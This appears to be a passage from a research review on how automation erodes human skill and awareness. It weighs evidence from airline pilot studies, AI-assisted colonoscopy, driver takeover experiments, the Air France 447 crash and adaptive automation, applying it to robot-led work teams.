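Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Each completed a simulator session of about five hours with a second pilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route in three ways: with the autopilot, by hand with a display called the flight director showing which control movements to make, and by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error if a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or pushed the course needle to the end of its scale.

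As they arrived in the airport area, pilots missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot, 23% with the flight director and 15% with only the basic instruments. They missed 2%, 10% and 10% of their assigned altitudes, and almost never left their course. None of these differences was significant. Pilots had the most trouble when they abandoned a landing and climbed away, missing 12 of 32 speeds in one of the two hand-flying conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact, although only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

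The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. The pilots had to navigate by charts and ground-based radio beacons. They had all trained thoroughly in this method but no longer practised it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
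| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Four pilots also failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. The pilots clearly remembered how to work the beacon equipment. They made mistakes when they had to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, tasks the computer normally does for them.

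In a third test, Casner and colleagues secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, then introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot noticed something was wrong, but about a third did not compare the faulty altimeter or heading indicator with the working ones elsewhere in the cockpit. Twelve of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. When the researchers made every airspeed reading wrong, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft until the stall warning shook the control column, and half of them set it off between 4 and 13 times.

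It's hard to say how much of this is forgetting. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group, so their evidence that the pilots once had the skills is mostly the pilots' own memory of their training. Perhaps many pilots would have mishandled a total loss of reliable airspeed at any point in their careers. Pilots who said they sometimes practised diagnosing odd instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, which could mean that the practice covered only a few familiar faults. The three tests also had no common scale, so one may have been harder than another. The conclusion is more believable because Mengelkoch and colleagues found the same split between hand and thinking skills using a before-and-after test.

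Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggested that pilots who habitually stop following the automation lose the skills it replaces. But they recorded the thoughts and errors in the same session, so mind-wandering that day could have caused the errors without any loss of skill.

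### Recent practice and fine control

A 10-knot or 300-foot limit misses a lot of detail about how pilots fly. For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) recorded how closely pilots kept to their path and speed and how much they moved the controls to do it. His 66 participants, who flew Boeing 737s for a British low-fares airline, had just passed their annual licence check in the simulator and stayed for one more exercise.

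In the exercise, the aircraft had one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. The pilot had to slow down, join the radio beam that guides aircraft to the runway and follow it down through a shifting crosswind. The cloud was lower than forecast, so the pilot then had to abandon the landing and climb away on one engine. A qualified examiner scored 78% of the pilots in the desirable range. The other 22% were weaker but still tolerable, even though they had all satisfied an examiner earlier in the same visit.

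Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Ebbatson then compared two kinds of manual experience: career hours in older, less automated aircraft, and the number of approaches flown largely by hand in the previous month, which averaged three. Pilots who had flown more by hand that month held their speed more steadily on the approach (a correlation of −0.436 between recent practice and variation in speed). Pilots with more career hours in older aircraft tended to use the controls more smoothly in some phases of flight, but they did not fly more accurately.

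Ebbatson concluded that recent practice matters more than career experience, but his thesis supports this less firmly than it seems to. He tested recent practice against 74 measures and found 12 significant relationships, where chance would produce about four. However, the published p-values imply that he used one-sided tests for recent practice and stricter two-sided tests for career experience. With two-sided tests for both, only five of the 12 relationships would remain significant, compared with six for career experience. Those five include the result for speed, which is the most relevant to safety.

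The direction of cause is also uncertain, because weak skill could be a cause of little practice as well as a result of it. Some pilots whom Ebbatson interviewed described hand-flying as a catch-22, because switching off the automation risked straying outside the limits and leaving it on risked losing the skill. A pilot who already flies badly by hand has a good reason to leave the autopilot on.

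Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, used a difference in practice that pilots do not choose from one flight to the next. Short-haul pilots land several times a week, while long-haul pilots may land only two or three times a month. The researchers randomly selected 126 pilots from one European airline. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the four groups:

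| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

Comparing the middle two groups helps separate the effect of recent practice from the effects of age and time since training. Short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had left flight school about six years earlier, but they had landed seven times as often in the past month. The captains should have flown better if recent practice mattered most, and worse if age or time since training did.

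Every pilot flew a ten-minute approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud, without the autopilot or flight director. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and a pilot's fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor the researchers examined. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total hours or time since flight school.

However, the long-haul pilots all flew the Airbus A340, and the short-haul pilots all flew the A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers expected pilots to control both with similar precision, but they couldn't rule out an effect of the aircraft. Some of the gap may also reflect flying style. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar found that pilots made constant small corrections to follow the vertical beam in 77.8% of short-haul approaches, compared with 56.7% of long-haul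 ones. Pilots who let a small deviation stand save effort and may still be able to correct it. But the pilots were told to fly as accurately as possible, so style can't be the whole explanation.

The difference can be large enough to matter. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers on a similar approach at the end of a 45-minute night session. They used the licence test's limit of one mark, or "dot", on the display, which is tighter than the full swing of the needle that Casner and colleagues used. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded it. With so few failures, the difference in failures alone could be chance (p is about 0.07 on a standard test), but the captains' average errors were also more than twice as large. The groups also differed in age, experience and training. The captains' last two simulator sessions had concentrated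 on decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. These pilots seem to overlap with the 126, so the two results shouldn't count as independent.

These experiments are good evidence that fine control gets worse without practice, but weaker evidence that automation is the cause, because both fleets are highly automated. Long-haul pilots land rarely because their flights are long, and would still land only a few times a month without an autopilot.

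Together, the pilot studies suggest that navigation and diagnosis fade most, fine control becomes less precise, and basic steering lasts longest. But manual and thinking skills are hard to separate. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they fly a large jet by predicting what it will do, and holding a steady speed, the skill that seems most sensitive to lack of practice, depends heavily on that prediction.

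### What pilots say about their own skills

Ebbatson asked his pilots whether flying a highly automated aircraft had affected their manual ability. Among them, 77% said their skills had deteriorated, 16% saw no effect and 7% thought they had improved. Many of those who reported improvement were young pilots still gaining experience on large jets. Unlike the comparisons between fleets, this compares each pilot's current ability with their ability years earlier, but it relies on the pilots' memories of how well they used to fly.

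Pilots may well overrate their own flying. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for their licence. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, describing Gillen's 2008 work on the same subject, note that pilots rated themselves higher than they flew. That tendency would make pilots more credible when they say their skills have declined. But pilots have heard for decades that automation erodes skill, and someone who expects to have lost an ability may remember having had more of it.

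In an October 2026 interview with The New Indian Express, *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'* (2026), the safety consultant and former Boeing instructor Captain Mohan Ranganathan said that pilots rely too much on automation and are gradually losing their manual skills. He offered no measurements, and he also blamed the quality of training for repeated tail strikes, in which an aircraft's tail hits the runway. An instructor who watches a bad landing can't easily tell whether the pilot has lost a skill or was poorly trained.

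### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The studies of pilots since 2009 compare different people at one time. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) compares the same doctors before and after AI was introduced. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

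In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of an examination then determined whether the software was on, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the software arrived, to let doctors get used to it, and compared examinations without AI over roughly three months before and three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

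| | Before AI | After, software off | After, software on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the software, the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of detection were still about 31% lower.

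Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients were slightly younger, and the researchers adjusted for age only by whether someone was over or under 60. They didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. Busier doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

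The detection rate with the software on was also lower than expected. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the software should have raised the rate well above the earlier 28.4%, but it reached only 25.3%. One explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Another is that the doctors had become less careful whether or not the software was on, and the software made up part of the difference. The researchers favour an explanation like the second, and suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because their doctors were already doing worse without it. Data from centres that never received the software would have shown whether detection fell there too.

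About two-thirds of the overall decline also came from the five female doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The centres with the highest rates beforehand also fell the most, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

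Even if the decline is real, it might not be a loss of skill. The doctors did 648 examinations without the software in the second period, so they had not stopped practising, and they had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had AI for colonoscopy, and another in which doctors found fewer breast cancers when they expected AI support. Refresher training might do little to correct such changes in effort and attention.

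Others described the finding more confidently. A comment quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, which supplies journalists with scientists' comments, said AI still found more cancers overall. However, the published comparison covers adenomas rather than cancers, and the gap between 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it is small enough to be chance.

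Budzyń and colleagues asked for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work under both arrangements in random order. In 2026 one of them, Yuichi Mori, told Scientific American that researchers still needed more studies to confirm the effect and that deskilling had no established solution.

### Setting the target and following the plan

In all of these studies, the professionals still make decisions that a robot's human teammate may not get to make. A pilot using an autopilot chooses its mode and its target, such as an altitude to climb to or a route for the flight management computer to follow, and the machine works out how to get there. A doctor using the colonoscopy software moves the camera and judges whether a marked patch is really a growth. By contrast, in the Lego team's autonomous arrangement, people did only the manual work.

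Planning is therefore the skill most at risk in a robot-led team. It resembles the navigation that the 747 pilots did badly. Those pilots had at least entered their own routes into the computer for years, while someone who only receives assignments gets less practice at planning, so the pilots' results may understate the loss. No experiment on robot-led teams has tested this, and the comparison applies only to people who used to plan, such as a supervisor who drew up the day's schedule by hand.

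Pilots can also practise when they want to. Eleven of the 16 pilots in the 747 study said they sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, and this didn't disrupt the airline's schedule. A worker on a robot-led team can't take over the planning for an afternoon without changing everyone else's work.

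## What happens when the leading system fails

When the robot leading a team stops, a worker who has never planned the team's day may have to plan it immediately. How well the worker copes depends on how much time they have and how much they need. Most measurements come from driving, where one person resumes control of one car, usually within seconds.

### The steps of a takeover

A takeover has five steps: noticing the failure, working out the state of the task, choosing what to do, acting, and bringing the task back under stable control. People don't always finish one step before starting the next, and a driver may brake first and find out why afterwards. The steps are still useful, because lost awareness and lost skill do most of their harm at different ones. In the Lego team, if the robot stopped with a kit in its grip, they would look like this:

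| Step | In the Lego team | Effect of lost awareness | Effect of lost skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | See that the robot has stopped | A delay, unless an alarm sounds | Small for an obvious stop, larger for a subtle fault |
| Work out the state | Find out what the assistant is building and which kits remain | The longest delay | Small |
| Choose | Decide who will fetch the remaining kits | A plan based on wrong facts | A slow or poor plan |
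| Act | Tell the assistant and fetch the first kit | Small | Slow or clumsy work |
| Stabilise | Get every kit back within its deadline | Further surprises | Repeated corrections |

An alarm can alert even a distracted person almost instantly, but that person still has to find out what the assistant is building. Choosing what to do next could easily take the longest. Volunteers in the 2014 Lego experiment needed 315 seconds on average to make a whole schedule by hand. A team whose robot stopped halfway through would have fewer jobs to divide, but planning would use up some of the ten minutes allowed for each kit.

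Some indirect evidence supports this division between awareness and skill. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers in a simulator. The drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself. Seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash site, it beeped and prompted them to take over and change lanes.

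The researchers tried to predict each driver's reaction times from facts such as age and driving experience, then checked how much adding other measures improved the predictions. Measures of awareness reduced the error by about 9% for the time drivers took to press the button that returned control to them. A measure called spare capacity reduced it by only 3%, which was not significant. For the time until the first deliberate steering or braking, spare capacity reduced the error by about 12% and awareness by 6%. Awareness therefore seemed to matter most for the first reaction, and spare capacity for the deliberate response.

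Spare capacity is roughly how capable a driver felt minus how demanding the takeover seemed, together with some eye movements. It is not the same as skill. Drivers gave the ratings after each takeover, so a slow or frightening one may have led them to rate themselves as less capable. The awareness measures also came from ratings and eye movements rather than a freeze probe. The best predictor of how quickly drivers looked back at the road was how often they glanced at it, so that prediction is nearly circular.

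*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found that experience made a difference to how people chose to intervene. Its 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore tunnels and could step in once per mission by giving it a new point to drive to. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Novices stepped in earliest, so they had no trouble noticing that something was wrong. But the robot did not cover a significantly larger area after a novice's help than it did alone. Experienced operators waited to see whether the robot would recover, then pointed it away from the obstacle, while less experienced people sometimes sent it into a narrow tunnel.

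The novices were also about as confident as the experienced operators. This fits the idea that people without the skill fail at choosing rather than noticing, and may not realise it. The evidence is weak because there were only five experienced operators, and the analysis seems to treat each person's four missions as the work of four different people. The novices had also never had the skill, whereas a worker who has lost it may still recognise a bad plan.

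### How long drivers take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants, is the largest collection of takeover times. It defines takeover time as the interval between a warning or critical event and the driver's first intervention by steering, braking or pressing a button. The studies' 520 average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and therefore no reason to hurry.

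Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device, against not using one | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no other task | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover, against the first | 1.00 second faster |
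| A request to take over, against none | 0.58 seconds faster |

The result for closed eyes rests on five or fewer studies, but the others were statistically significant.

Drivers who had more time used it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking the wheel, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one. Fast takeovers can be a bad sign because people respond fastest when they are about to crash, and some of the fast responses in the meta-analysis involved dangerously hard braking or steering.

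The improvement on the second takeover suggests that people would take longer than the average of 2.72 seconds to take over from a reliable machine. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people worked under several conditions, so many had recently practised taking over. A driver who has not had to take over in a year is more like somebody on their first attempt. The averages also leave out people who never reacted, and nearly all the studies used simulators, where participants faced no risk of injury.

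Average takeover times also obscure the drivers most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82). They warned that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their results can't establish how much warning is safe.

### Touching the controls and regaining control

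Takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first touch of the wheel or pedal, when the car may still be heading for a collision. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied what happened next, using real-road recordings from cars whose systems control both speed and steering while the driver supervises. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off.

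The researchers measured danger by time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by how fast that gap is shrinking. In 78.5% of these takeovers, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the system switched off was lower than in the five seconds before. The median time until the conflict ended was about 2.1 seconds. They estimated that about a quarter of the conflicts were still unresolved after five seconds.

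The 78.5% isn't necessarily evidence of poor driving, because a competent driver can produce the same pattern. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the closing speed is c and the gap is s, the driver must reduce the closing speed at a rate of at least c²/2s, or 1.7 metres per second squared, to avoid a crash. But the time to collision falls at first unless that rate is above c²/s, or 3.3 metres per second squared. A driver who slows at 2.5 metres per second squared will stop closing with 10 metres to spare, even though the time to collision falls before it rises.

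Drivers also tend to take over because a gap is shrinking, so the gap can be expected to keep shrinking for a moment. Wang and Zhou had no comparison with people who had been driving by hand all along, so they could not measure how much of the delay came from being out of the loop. Some of the recordings came from enthusiasts who contributed their own drives and probably understood their systems better than most drivers. Still, the recordings show that a driver who has touched the pedal may need several more seconds to make the car safe.

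### Comparing the steps with the time available

When a system asks the driver for help, the time left before something goes wrong is called the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines the takeover buffer as the time budget minus the takeover time, which ends with the driver's first deliberate input. A negative buffer means that time runs out before the driver begins to respond. A driver with a positive buffer can still crash before stabilising the car, so the example below also subtracts the time needed to stabilise it.

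Suppose the car gives seven seconds' warning, a common figure in experiments. The alert driver's first input comes after 2.7 seconds, close to the average in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, and stabilising takes 2.1 seconds, the median in Wang and Zhou's recordings. Everything else in this table is invented:

| Seconds spent on each step | Alert and practised | Lost awareness | Lost skill | Lost both |
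|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Work out the state | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Choose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **First input after** | **2.7** | **4.2** | **3.2** | **4.7** |
| Stabilise | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| **Stable after** | **4.8** | **6.3** | **7.4** | **8.9** |
| Left from 7 seconds | 2.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

The driver who has lost skill touches the controls one second before the driver who has lost awareness, but only the first driver runs out of time. An experiment that measured only the time to first input would therefore rank the two drivers in the wrong order. This result depends on the assumption that a rusty driver needs twice as long to stabilise the car. Nobody has measured this, and the result is a reason to do so.

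Removing the alarm would change the order. If a driver who had stopped watching took 2.7 seconds to notice the problem instead of 0.7 seconds, the car would be stable only after 8.3 seconds, and this driver would crash too. A time budget of ten seconds would be enough for all four drivers. The studies reviewed by Liang and colleagues recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they tested different situations and judged success differently. A longer budget is not always better, because drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

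The same calculation should work for a robot-led team, with minutes in place of seconds. But the time available would depend on the next deadline, and nobody has timed the steps.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The Bureau d'Enquêtes et d'Analyses (BEA), France's air accident investigation office, reconstructed the flight in its final report (2012), mainly from the flight recorders, which searchers had recovered from the seabed two years after the crash.

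The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls changed to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

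One of the co-pilots said almost at once that he had the controls, an excellent takeover time by the usual measure. He then pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. The stall warning sounded briefly, stopped, then sounded again for almost a minute. He kept pulling the nose up for most of that time. Less than a minute after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft had left the range of speeds and angles in which it could fly normally.

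When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, killing everyone on board. The airspeed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most. For most of the descent, the aircraft was stalled but otherwise working.

The crew completed the first step by noticing the failure and saying aloud that they had lost the speeds, but they did not work out the state of the aircraft. The BEA concluded that they never connected the missing speeds with the procedure for that fault and never understood that they were stalling. The co-pilot also mishandled the aircraft, as his first control movements were too large for that altitude.

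The stall warning made the aircraft's state harder to work out. It stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to treat the readings as valid. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. A pilot who did not know this could have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the problem.

*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) cites the crash as a case of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which the crew could neither find the cause nor respond. The BEA's findings give some support to this explanation and to the skill degradation that Veitch and colleagues blamed, but also to other explanations. The report lists, among other factors, the lack of training in hand-flying at high altitude, the lack of a clear display showing that the airspeeds disagreed, poor cooperation between the co-pilots once they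 were confused, and the possibility that the first brief warnings seemed false.

An accident report is strong evidence of what happened in the aircraft, because the recorders capture what the pilots did with the controls, what the instruments measured and what the crew said. Investigators have to infer from those facts what the crew understood. In this case, the inference that the crew did not know they were stalling is a good one, because pilots who knew would not have kept the nose up.

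The report can't show that years of flying with automation caused the mistakes. The investigators had no test of these pilots' manual flying at high altitude from earlier in their careers, and no comparable crew that had used less automation. In the other flights they reviewed that lost airspeed readings in cruise, the crews kept control, so the fault alone did not make a crash likely. But one crash and those safe flights can't show how the crews differed in skill or awareness.

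The same difficulty appears in other investigations. Tsamados and colleagues describe the US Army's findings after its Patriot air-defence systems fired on friendly aircraft. The Army admitted that operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking, but it also found that training standards were missing and procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. Any of these problems could have contributed to the mistakes.

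### Whether failures cost more when the machine does more

Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment varied how much the computer did and made the automation fail several times. During normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse than those who had.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, ranked the systems in 18 experiments by degree of automation. The degree rises when a machine takes over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action instead of analysing information, or does more of any one stage. As it rose, people performed better and had less work while the automation functioned, but they had poorer awareness and performed worse when it failed. Human factors researchers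 call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The costs seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions, which is when a machine starts to take the lead. A program that displays which kits are late leaves the decisions to the team, whereas one that assigns people their next task makes those decisions for them. If this boundary is real, it should matter a lot for robot schedulers.

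Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment leads to a slightly different prediction for the Lego team. The volunteers in the autonomous arrangement did not choose the assignments, which the meta-analysis suggests is harmful, but they kept building by hand, which the experiment suggests is protective.

The meta-analysis combined the experiments' results mainly by whether they were statistically significant, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Eighteen experiments is also a small sample for locating a boundary, given how much the tasks differed.

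Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) raised a different objection in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They tested the prediction with professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear control room and did not find the trade-off. They argued that a pattern found mostly in simpler laboratory tasks may not carry over to complex work. It might not because control-room operators work in crews, follow written procedures and rehearse failures, unlike students who have just learned a simulation.

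In a reply published the same year, *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued that the experiment had not tested their claim. They criticised the choice of automation and how Jamieson and Skraaning had measured awareness. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the automation had brought the benefit that was supposed to come with a drawback. They noted that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect, and that the experiment may have been too small to detect it.

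The nuclear experiment's lack of a routine measure is a serious gap, but the meta-analysis also predicted worse performance after a failure, which an experiment can test without that measure. The small sample is a harder objection to answer. Professional operators are scarce, and a small experiment that finds no difference may have missed one. The nuclear experiment is therefore a reason to doubt that the effect is universal, but it is weak evidence that the effect is absent from control rooms. The laboratory results are probably a better guide to robot-led teams that have never rehearsed a breakdown, while teams that rehearse one every month may be more like the nuclear crews.

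### When letting the machine lead pays

If a machine brings a gain on normal runs and a cost when it fails, it should lead only if it fails rarely enough. Take a person who leads every run as the baseline. Let g be the amount by which a normal machine-led run beats that baseline, and d the amount by which a run falls short of it when the machine fails and the person has to take over. If the machine fails in a share p of runs, its average advantage is:

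(1 − p) × g − p × d

Suppose letting a machine lead gains a team g points in each run where the machine works and loses it d points in each run where the machine fails. If the machine fails in a fraction p of runs, the average gain per run is (1 − p)g − pd, which is positive when p is below g/(g + d). With invented figures of g = 10 and d = 40, this break-even failure rate is 20%. If the team then loses skill and its takeovers go worse, so that d rises to 90, the break-even rate falls to 10%. A machine that fails in 15% of runs would go from gaining the team an average of 2.5 points per run to losing it 5, even though the machine has not changed.

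Measuring the machine against the current team can hide this loss. Suppose a run originally scored 50 when a person led, 60 when the machine led normally and 10 when the machine failed, so g = 10 and d = 40. After the team loses skill, a failed run scores −40 and a run led by a person scores 40. Comparing the machine with the current team then gives g = 20 and d = 80, which puts the break-even rate back at 20%. The machine looks as worthwhile as before because runs led by a person have got worse along with the takeovers.

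A manager who makes this comparison might respond to the poor takeovers by automating more. Tsamados and colleagues describe this cycle, in which organisations consider further automation because their operators can no longer intervene effectively.

If the lumberjack effect holds, more automation raises both the gain when the system works (g) and the loss when it fails (d), measured against a person leading alone. Suppose a program that only suggests assignments has g = 6 and d = 14, while a robot that makes them has g = 10 and d = 40. The program is better than a person leading alone if it fails in fewer than 30% of runs, and the robot if it fails in fewer than 20%. If both fail in 15% of runs, the program gains 3 points per run on average and the robot 2.5. At equal failure rates, the robot is better than the program only if they fail in fewer than about 13% of runs.

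The formula is least helpful for rare and very damaging failures. With g = 10 and d = 9,990, the machine has to fail in fewer than one run in a thousand. To be 95% confident of that, a manager would need to see about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 150 working days at 20 runs a day. During those months, the workers would get no practice at taking over, so d would probably rise. The formula also treats every failure as equally damaging, although a bad schedule that nobody notices for an hour may do much more damage than a breakdown.

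### Stepping in when software agents do the work

Software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer, still need a lot of help. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). If every intervention counted as a failure, p would be above 50%, and letting the agent lead would be worthwhile only if an intervention took less effort than an uninterrupted run saved. That is possible, since an intervention may be a one-line correction. But the figure leaves out unsuccessful tasks, including any that a person tried and failed to rescue. The value of an intervention also depends on who makes it. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the robot did no better with help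 from novices than alone, and on one of the four maps it did better alone than with human help. Programmers who learned their trade with an agent writing the code may be like those novices when the agent gets stuck.

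## Ways of keeping people able to take over

To keep people aware and skilled enough to take over, designers and trainers can give them back some of the work, show them what the machine is doing, or make them practise without it. Each of these takes some of the time or effort that the machine saves. Alternatively, designers can rely less on people taking over and build a machine that fails safely by itself.

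### Handing back some of the work

In adaptive automation, the division of work between person and machine changes during the task. It can change on a schedule or in response to a trigger, such as a drop in performance or a physiological signal. Designers have used it to give overloaded people more help and to give bored people some work back. Only giving work back helps people keep track of a task that a machine is doing.

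The clearest benefits come from giving people more help. In Parasuraman (2009), people supervised several unmanned vehicles with automation that responded when their accuracy at noticing changes fell below a threshold. They noticed more changes and reported less workload than with automation that did not respond to them. They also had better situational awareness with either kind of automation than when working by hand, but this doesn't show how they would cope if the automation failed.

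Switching control between person and machine on a timetable has produced mixed results. In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) alternated manual control with a low, intermediate or high level of automation, which ran for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time. People performed best with low-level automation, in which the computer only helped carry out actions. Intermediate levels, in which it helped with decisions, gave people better awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The longer the automation ran, the better people did on a second monitoring task. A timetable that gives people more manual control may therefore take attention away from their other work.

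*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) tested the use of brain signals to adjust the level of automation in air traffic control. Fourteen professional Italian controllers each supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich airport, with about 100 aircraft in each. In one, the automation stayed at a high level and the controllers stepped in only if aircraft came too close together. In the other, software estimated each controller's vigilance from scalp electrodes and reset the automation level every five minutes. If vigilance had mostly been low, controllers had to give more instructions by hand, resolve conflicts and answer questions about the traffic.

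| Measure | Automation stayed high | Automation adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score (roughly 0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Self-rated workload | 38 | 43 |

Average score (p = 0.0023) and time at low vigilance (p = 0.002) differed significantly, but workload did not. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner when the automation adapted (p = 0.045).

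The vigilance score is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers trained the software on a 15-minute recording of each controller, assuming that vigilance was high in the first five minutes and low in the last five. But the controllers had answered two questions about the traffic in the first five minutes, so the software may have learned to recognise when a controller was answering questions. The lower level of automation also made people answer questions, which could have raised their scores.

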